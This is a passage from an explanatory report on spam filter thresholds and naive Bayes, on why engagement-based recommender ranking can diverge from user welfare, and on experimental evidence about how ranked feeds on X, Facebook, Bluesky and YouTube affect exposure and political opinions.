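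Their experiment shows how demanding c = 999 is. They mixed 481 spam messages with 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists. Letting all the spam through would incur a penalty of 481, while losing one wanted message would incur 999, so a filter that lost even one was worse than no filter. The filter beat having none only when they restricted it to 300 words and reduced each word to its base form. It then lost no wanted messages, but caught only about 63% of the spam. They concluded that it wasn't safe to let the filter delete what it caught. With c at 9, the filter was clearly worth having, and caught up to 78% of the spam.

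A spam folder lowers c because the recipient can still find the message. A mail provider can therefore use more than one threshold, for instance moving messages to the folder at 0.9 and refusing them only at 0.999. SpamBayes, a free filter that grew out of Graham's essay, used two thresholds and put messages that scored between them in an "unsure" folder for the user to check, as 150sec describes.

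When Gmail refuses a message, it returns an error code and a reason, so an honest sender can fix the problem and try again. If the message goes to the spam folder instead, the sender usually gets no warning.

The value of c can also change as a filter improves. Graham noted that people are more likely to ignore everything in the spam folder when the filter is very good, which makes each false positive more dangerous. By the formula above, a better filter therefore needs a higher threshold.

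### Why naive Bayes works although its assumption is false

Words in real messages clearly don't appear independently. An email that contains "unsubscribe" is much more likely than others to contain "click" as well.

Suppose two words are each 10 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and always appear together. Seeing both gives no more evidence than seeing one, so if spam and legitimate mail are equally likely to begin with, the true odds that the message is spam are 10 to 1. Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice and gets 100 to 1, which puts the probability of spam at 0.990 when it should be 0.909.

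With a threshold of 0.5, this mistake changes nothing, because both numbers are on the same side. Double counting usually exaggerates a conclusion that was right anyway, and a filter only needs to put each message on the correct side of the threshold. Graham found that few messages ended up with middling probabilities, as one would expect from a method that exaggerates, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered.

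Naive Bayes also benefits from being simple. With 500 features, it has to estimate only about a thousand numbers (two for each feature, one for spam and one for wanted mail), so a modest collection of old mail is enough to train it. Sahami and colleagues tried a slightly more complex model that divided junk into pornography and everything else. It caught 77.0% of junk, compared with 94.2% for the simpler model, partly because it had less data to estimate each number.

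The exaggeration matters near a strict threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the filter in the two-word example would wrongly hide a message whose real probability of being spam is 0.909. Sahami and colleagues didn't believe that their filter's probabilities were very accurate, and kept a threshold of 0.999 only after looking closely at the values it produced. A score of 0.999 from naive Bayes therefore doesn't mean that one such message in a thousand is wanted. To find the real proportion, an operator has to check a large number of messages with that score.

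### What large providers use now

One way to drop the independence assumption is to look at words in context, and Graham suggested using pairs of words. In his mail, "offers" alone had a spam probability of 0.96, but he expected "special offers" to score 0.99 and "approach offers" (as in "this approach offers") to score 0.1 or less.

Neural text models can also use word order and connections across a whole message. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) built six neural filters to study how attackers evade them. The filters range from a simple network to DistilBERT, a small language model trained first on general text and then on spam.

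Google added a large language model to Gmail's defences in 2024 and trained it on spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*. The model also reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam a day as Gmail did before. Google does not explain how Gmail combines the model's output with authentication and reputation.

The training signal still comes from users. Google's *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters* describes the system as machine learning "powered by user feedback". Graham wanted each person to have a separate filter, trained only on that person's mail. In Graham's own mail, the word "Lisp", a programming language, worked almost like a password because no spam contained it. A provider with billions of accounts can learn from many more examples and detect when the same message arrives in thousands of inboxes. That is useful because, as Androutsopoulos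 and colleagues point out, spam is defined by blind mass mailing, not by its text. But with a shared filter, the garden centre's offer may go to a keen gardener's spam folder because other customers reported it.

### What the accuracy figures measure

In November 2022 Google was blocking about 15 billion messages a day, which it described as 99.9% of all spam, phishing and malware, according to Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks*. In December 2024 Google repeated the claim and added that the new language model alone "blocks 20% more spam than before". The two percentages can't refer to the same mail, because a filter that already stops 999 of every 1,000 spam messages can stop only one more, an improvement of 0.1%. The 20% must refer to something narrower, perhaps the messages that simpler checks had let through, but Google doesn't say what.

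The 99.9% figure also depends on what counts as spam. If 15 billion blocked messages a day are 99.9% of the total, about 15 million get through. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, so each would receive roughly one spam message every six months. Many would probably say they get far more, perhaps because they count marketing mail that Google treats as legitimate. Google also has to estimate how much spam it missed, presumably relying heavily on user reports.

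Google also reported that users complained of 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Better filtering could explain the drop, but so could scams that are harder for people to recognise.

All these figures leave out false positives, and how much that matters depends on c. Imagine a filter that receives 1,000 spam messages, stops 999 of them, and hides one wanted message. Google could truthfully advertise it as 99.9% effective, whether c is 999 or 9. If c = 999, the hidden message counts as much as 999 missed spam messages, so the filter's weighted error is 1 + 999 = 1,000, the same as with no filter. If c = 9, the weighted error is 1 + 9 = 10, a hundredth as much.

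Senders track inbox placement, the share of their messages that reach the inbox. Alaa's *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* reports that Gmail's rate fell from 90.97% to 81.57% between the first and third quarters of 2026, based on data from the email company Validity. A stricter filter, the tougher enforcement of the bulk-sender rules, or a rise in unwanted mail could have caused the drop. Inbox placement counts every message that misses the inbox as a failure, including those the recipient would have deleted unread.

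## Why is engagement a poor guide to what users want?

A recommender that ranks by engagement relies on revealed preferences. These are often a reasonable guide to what users want, since someone who plays a song forty times probably likes it, but they can also be misleading.

Suppose a company tests two feeds. On feed A, each user views 10 items worth +2 each, then has had enough and stops. On feed B, each user views 40 items worth −0.5 each. An item's worth is what the user gets from it minus what they would have got from doing something else with the time, so even a pleasant item can have negative worth if the user would have been better off sleeping.

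B wins a test based on engagement, because people look at four times as many items. But users' welfare is 10 × 2 = +20 under A and 40 × (−0.5) = −20 under B. Running the test on more people only measures B's lead in engagement more precisely.

### A user with an impulsive side and a reflective side

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to explain why anyone would stay for 40 items that aren't worth the time. They assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users as well off as possible, so greed can't explain anything that goes wrong. The difficulty is that the platform can observe only users' behaviour.

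In the model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and looks at items one after another. Each item hooks the impulsive side with probability p, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to leave.

The reflective side looks ahead and cares about the whole session. Each item gives it an average value of v while it is interested and nothing once its interest has ended. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Every item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness" and q its "span", and they count only the reflective side's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

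A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts as long as the reflective side is interested, which is 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase, the user wants to leave but keeps getting hooked. It lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. Adding up the phases gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

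The model also assumes that users know roughly how their visits tend to turn out, and open the app only if they expect to gain from it.

The table shows what happens when a platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else. It uses W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8 to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
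| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions on the platform grow from 5 items to 15, and then its users leave, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions gives the user zero welfare. This would explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

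The platform can't tell from session length whether users are worse off, because better content lengthens sessions too. With p = 0 and a span of 8/9, the average session is 9 items long, the same as in the third row, but welfare is 18 instead of 6.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the most engaging content can fail to be the best for the user in only two ways. It may be more moreish than the best content, or it may have a longer span but a lower value per item, like a string of tutorial videos where one short video would have been enough. The second failure can affect even someone with perfect self-control.

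They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. They compare the platform to a party host who refills whichever bowl the guests empty. This works well for salad, but guests who have finished the crisps may want the host to take the bowl away.

Removing everything moreish is not always the best policy, because moreish items may also be the ones people enjoy. If v in the example rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, welfare rises from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55 and then falls.

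Feed B fits this model. Its average of −0.5 could come from ten items worth +1 each, followed by thirty worth −1 each. But a user who foresaw a net loss of 20 would never open the app, so B can win the test only if users misjudge the value of a visit or come for some other reason, such as messages from friends. The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is unusually good at foreseeing such losses. Real users may take a long time to notice them, in which case B could go on winning.

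### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

The model shows how behaviour can mislead a platform, but not how often it does. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by asking people about the posts in their own feeds.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

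The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers varied in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
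| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows compare engagement with stated preference most directly. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred those the ranking had picked, so engagement was of some use as a guide. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed.

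The chronological feed came entirely from accounts people followed, and it was less angry than the engagement-based feed, so their choice of accounts doesn't fully explain the angry tweets they see. People might still have wanted the angriest tweets from those accounts, but the researchers could check this because they asked about each tweet.

The study has some limits. Judging twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Readers' own political views may have affected how they rated authors' anger and hostility, but the language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar ratings.

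### Posts at odds with users' values

People's values are more stable than their view of one tweet, which may depend on their mood. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their personal values in September and October 2024, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. They then used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. Among posts from accounts each person followed, they examined which ones X was more likely to promote in the For You feed.

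They compared the results using rank correlation, which is +1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is reversed. The values common in posts from followed accounts had a correlation of +0.30 with users' own values, while the values that X's ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking tended to favour the posts that fitted those values less well. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a compatible result. When people had their feeds re-ranked by values they chose, the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based one.

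A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and most of it came from Democrats, at −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. A preregistered replication found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore fairly solid for Democrats, but there may be no relation for Republicans. Participants also underestimated the mismatch, as both groups thought the feed amplified values mildly in line with their own.

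Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the pattern. The posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between +0.22 and +0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and +0.06 among Republicans, presumably because people often reply to disagree.

Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like in X's published weights from 2023. If all the other interactions were likes, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight (6.8 × 27 = 184, against 93 for the rest). A rare action could therefore strongly influence the feed.

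This explanation is less certain than the correlation. The study is observational, so it did not test whether changing the weight on replies would change the feed. The data on participants' own behaviour is also limited, with 961 labelled interactions from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the explanation is based on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test with more data.

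Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the university institute that helped to fund the study, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This overstates the results, since users were less likely to like or repost such content.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had tried to move towards a better measure in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that product teams would stop focusing on "helping you find relevant content" and aim for "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Mosseri (2018), the head of Facebook's News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher. It would also put posts from friends and family ahead of those from publishers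 and businesses.

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but research had suggested that passively watching videos was worse for them than talking to each other. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the Wall Street Journal's report on leaked internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

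To measure what was "meaningful", Facebook used the points system described earlier and added multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The system favoured substantial comments, but people also write these when they quarrel.

Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things white people are "guilty of saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to raise its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Publishers and parties had an interest in blaming Facebook, but the company's own data scientists also concluded that the heavy weight on reshares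 was giving angry people more reach.

The change worked by the company's main measures. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close friends and family more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Yet when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

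Facebook's formula boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020, the company reduced this boost for posts about civic matters and health, and staff then proposed reducing it more widely. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, was a measure Facebook had introduced as a proxy for users' well-being, and the company was now protecting it against a change meant to limit false and divisive posts.

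The documents the Journal reported on support the claim that Facebook's measure of meaningful interaction also rewarded hostile interaction. A Facebook spokesman responded by pointing out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is a fair reply to the charge that Facebook caused those divisions, but it doesn't address the narrower claim about what the measure rewarded.

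Facebook counted an "angry" reaction as five likes (Nieman Lab, 2021), but it gave the same weight to "love", "sad" and "wow". The Cato Institute argued that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on which posts ranked higher.

This is true in total, but a feed ranks individual posts, and a post that mostly angered people got the same boost per reaction as one they loved. In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to that of four likes. By 2019, its data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The company eventually cut the weight to zero.

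### The case for engagement

Engagement has two big advantages over asking people. The first, which led platforms away from star ratings, is that there is much more of it. Platforms have few survey answers to learn from, which makes it much harder to predict what a given person would say about a given post.

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that most of this abundant data records quick emotional reactions, because they are more frequent than considered judgments. These reactions also vary less from person to person, which makes them easier for a model to predict. A recommender trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn most about what people do without thinking. The argument is theoretical and draws on earlier studies, and the paper doesn't test it directly.

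The second advantage of engagement is that it measures what people do rather than what they aspire to do. People may say they want things that they admire but skip, such as long articles about pension reform, and a feed built on stated preferences might be full of them.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gives evidence for both sides. The researchers asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read news articles, and trained models to predict each answer. They then gave 6,488 new participants one recommended article each, chosen by the "actual" model, by the "ideal" model or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. For example, the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity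 scandal, and the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips.

People chose to read the "actual" recommendation more often (52% versus 40%) and enjoyed it more (4.02 versus 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But those who got the "ideal" recommendation felt better off after reading it (3.91 versus 3.20) and thought their time was better spent (4.26 versus 3.87). They were also slightly more willing to use the service again.

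A platform that looked only at clicks would have picked the articles that people rated as doing them less good. But clicks went along with enjoyment, which is part of a good life. The answer "this made me better off" may also be aspirational, since the researchers asked straight after the reading, before anyone could have acted on the finance tips.

### Would people choose only views they agree with?

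Another worry is that people who could choose their feeds would fill them with opinions they agree with. Milli and colleagues found some support for this. They built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty the person had rated. This feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility between political sides than Twitter's ranking.

But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer tweets from the other side, which was also partly why it was more pleasant. Hostility towards the reader's own side also fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

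There may have been few polite posts from opponents to choose from, because the pool held only twenty tweets and half of them came from the engagement ranking. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those without hostility, hostile posts became much rarer and the share of posts from the reader's own side did not grow.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants scrolled through eight posts for a minute, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but while scrolling they didn't interact more with reliable sources. We can't infer how common such a gap is,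 because the researchers excluded the four people who didn't show one.

Each participant then chose from 15 real Facebook posts to build a feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by total engagement. The participants' feeds put more reliable sources at the top and were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed. One participant placed Fox News and CNN side by side so that the reader wouldn't hear only one kind of opinion.

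This is only weak evidence against the worry about agreeable views. The researchers made the pool of posts politically mixed, and the participants were choosing for somebody else. Someone can believe that an undecided teenager ought to read both sides without wanting to do so themselves. Milli and colleagues asked people about their own feeds, which is closer to what a platform would do, so their less encouraging result should count for more on this point.

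Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined themselves as a company trying to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable. This is another weakness of stated preferences, since someone may want accurate news and still be unable to pick it out.

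### Surveys as a check on engagement

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use a small number of surveys to find out where engagement is a reliable guide to what users want. If changes that lengthen sessions also tend to raise reported satisfaction, the platform can go on using its plentiful behavioural data. If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, it should rely on that data less.

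The platform can also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with how much they do spend. In the third row of the first table, the user wants 5 items and looks at 9. In the model, the excess is p/(1 − p), so an excess of 4 items means that p = 0.8. This measures moreishness, which the platform couldn't determine from session lengths alone. Minimising the excess shouldn't be its only goal, though, because someone who never opens the app has no excess.

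These checks need far fewer answers than ranking every post by survey would. But even a thousand people per group can be too few, as in the earlier A/B test example.

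## Do ranked feeds change what people see and believe about politics?

The worry about ranked feeds and politics combines three claims. Ranking changes what people see, and what they see changes both their idea of what other people think and their own opinions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a feed could double the number of furious posts someone sees without changing their opinions.

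### What people see

The best-controlled evidence on exposure comes from Bluesky, a social network similar to X that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. William Brady and colleagues ran an experiment there, published in Nature in 2026 and described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. They built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election. An engagement feed imitated the ranking on X and Meta's apps, a chronological feed served as the control, and a "diversified" feed gave less prominence to extreme accounts that post a lot.

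The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Northwestern gives the same figures for political posts. But Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the 80% probably applies only to outrage. The researchers wrote the ranking themselves, so they knew exactly how the feeds differed, but they tested an imitation of a real platform's ranking.

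The diversified feed contained less outrage and fewer toxic posts than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Northwestern says the feed was also designed to make toxic posts less likely to appear, but Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself". If Northwestern is right, part of the fall in toxic posts came directly from that design choice.

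In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would have seen in each of X's two feeds in the summer of 2023. The table gives the share of posts of each kind. A post can count in more than one row.

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
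| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, but the largest change was the loss of more than half the posts from news organisations.

X's ranking could produce this pattern without favouring conservatives as such. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) analysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more reach from the ranking than left-leaning ones, even in Democrats' feeds. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether X's owner, Elon Musk, had replied to or reposted it. Musk's own account appeared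 in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. The analysis is correlational, so it can't prove that agitation and Musk's attention caused the extra reach.

Ranking had a different effect on Meta's platforms. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users then saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, so Meta's ranking must have been showing them fewer such posts. The amount of uncivil language they saw on Facebook fell.

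The finding about untrustworthy sources may make Facebook's usual ranking look better than it is. After the election, the company temporarily changed its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a critique of the experiment, shows that these emergency measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed.

Ranking therefore clearly changes what people see, but the direction depends on the platform. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) found a left lean on YouTube, the opposite of the lean found on X.

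### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes

People often fear that recommenders surround them with opinions they already hold. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two versions of this fear: "filter bubbles", in which recommendations resemble what the person has already chosen, and "rabbit holes", in which they also become more extreme over time.

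Facebook users see a lot of content from like-minded sources, but complete bubbles are uncommon. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult US users in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from ones on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from their own side. Most of this material was not political, and political content made up 6.9% of the median user's feed.

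These figures don't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of having friends who vote the way you do. Efstratiou and colleagues could separate the two because they had both a chronological and a ranked feed for the same people. They used a measure that is 0 if accounts reach left- and right-leaning people without regard to party and 1 if every account reaches only one side. The measure was 0.15 in the chronological feed and 0.06 in the ranked feed, so people's choices of whom to follow sorted them by party more than the ranking did.

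Worries about rabbit holes centred mostly on YouTube. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, found that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender in leading people to it. But a chain of recommendations from a mild video to an extreme one doesn't show how many people follow it, or whether they would have found the extreme video anyway.

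In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) later used 100,000 automated accounts to separate YouTube's choices from the viewer's. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, which supports the filter-bubble claim. Following the recommendations further didn't lead to videos that were meaningfully more ideologically extreme, but a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. This partly supports the rabbit-hole claim.

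In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch the videos that real people had watched, so that YouTube would treat each bot like the person it copied. The bots could then behave differently from that person. According to Liu and colleagues, when a bot with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting that history.

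Liu and colleagues also review studies of what real people watch. Many views of political videos come from links on other websites, and people who watch extremist channels tend to subscribe to them already. This suggests that viewers' own preferences matter a great deal, although a recommendation may have first led them to the channel. YouTube also changed its recommender in 2019, so later research can't settle what the earlier version did.

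### What people think others believe

Feeds also give people an impression of what other people are like. Brady and colleagues surveyed their Bluesky users every week, and those with the engagement feed came to think their network was more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election.

These users also misjudged how acceptable other people found toxic posts, but the two accounts of the research give opposite directions for the error. Kellogg Insight reports that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was, while Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that they underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Both accounts call the direction surprising, which fits Kellogg's version better, since one would expect people who see more abuse to conclude that abuse is normal. Brady's explanation is that users see others objecting to toxic posts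 and infer disapproval, which fits only Kellogg's version.

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments in a simulated feed, with 7,295 participants in total. Engagement-based ranking filled the feed with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the participant's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such things, which made them intend to post more of them.

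On Bluesky, by contrast, users' own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly. Hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic or highly emotional posts on any of the feeds. These two months of real behaviour are stronger evidence than intentions in a simulation, so the claim that outrage in the feed makes ordinary users post more outrage looks doubtful. The claim about perceived hostility has better support, though the evidence comes from a left-leaning network in the weeks around an election.

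### Opinions when platforms turn ranking off

Milli and colleagues measured immediate reactions, so the slightly worse opinion of the other side that they found might fade within the hour. Several experiments have looked for longer-lasting changes in political attitudes.

The largest experiments were part of a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues kept users on a chronological feed for three months. This greatly reduced the time they spent on the platforms but did not significantly change their views on issues, their political knowledge or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

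Nyhan and colleagues tested filter bubbles more directly, by lowering the rank of everything from like-minded sources for some of 23,377 Facebook users. Over three months, the share of posts from like-minded sources fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from sources without a clear lean mostly filled the gap, so the treatment didn't expose people to a large amount of opposing views. None of the eight attitude measures changed, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

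In another of these experiments, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Those users then knew less about the news but were no less polarised, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

Meta's involvement is a reason for suspicion. But Nyhan and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they had the data, the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

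A better objection is that turning ranking off in the autumn of 2020 would leave much of its past influence in place. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked thousands of internal documents, told a reporter that many users had by then joined very large groups, which would have flooded their chronological feeds too (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

### Opinions when users turn ranking on

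Gauthier and colleagues could test this because X let its users choose between the two feeds. Before the experiment, 76% of their participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore turned ranking on, others turned it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

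Among those who started on the chronological feed, turning ranking on moved opinions to the right:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.
- The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 25.2%, against 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.
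- The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 40.9%, against 33.4%.

An index of all the questions about policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' opinions hardly changed. Party identification, affective polarisation and well-being didn't change in the sample as a whole.

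Turning ranking off moved the index 0.02 to the right, which is indistinguishable from zero. A full reversal of the effect of turning ranking on would have moved it about 0.12 to the left. The researchers would almost certainly have detected a shift that large, because the reported P value implies a standard error of about 0.02.

### Why turning ranking off doesn't undo its effects

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry mainly by the accounts people follow. Suppose someone switches from the chronological feed to the ranked one, sees posts from a conservative activist they had never heard of, and follows the activist. If they later switch back, they will still see the activist's posts, because X's chronological feed shows posts from everyone they follow. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may have followed many such accounts, so much of what ranking introduced stays in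 their feed after they turn it off.

The data partly support this. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had turned ranking on followed a conservative account, against 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. In the chronological feed that people who had turned ranking on would have seen, the share of posts from conservative accounts was also 9 percentage points higher. People who turned ranking off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

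But this part of the evidence comes from far fewer people than the main sample. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and the researchers could see which accounts 556 of them followed. The difference in following is only 3.7 percentage points, so it probably doesn't explain the whole asymmetry. People may also keep an opinion after they stop seeing the posts that persuaded them.

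Differences between the two groups could also explain the asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

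The asymmetry matters for the Meta experiments because Guess and colleagues only turned ranking off. Their participants had used ranked feeds before, and they may have discovered some of the pages and groups in their chronological feeds through Facebook's recommendations. The null result is good evidence that switching to a chronological feed for three months does little to change political attitudes, but it doesn't show whether years of ranking had already changed them.

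We also can't assume that Facebook's ranking had the same effect as X's. X's ranking promoted political posts and Meta's reduced them, so Meta's may have had much less political influence that could persist. Walter Quattrociocchi, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), calls the results from X and Meta complementary and warns that the direction of the effect could differ in other countries. An experiment that turns ranking on for new Facebook users would help settle the question.

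### Changing only the hostile posts

Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things at once, including, on X, how much news, entertainment and politics people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranking and changed only the position or number of hostile political posts.

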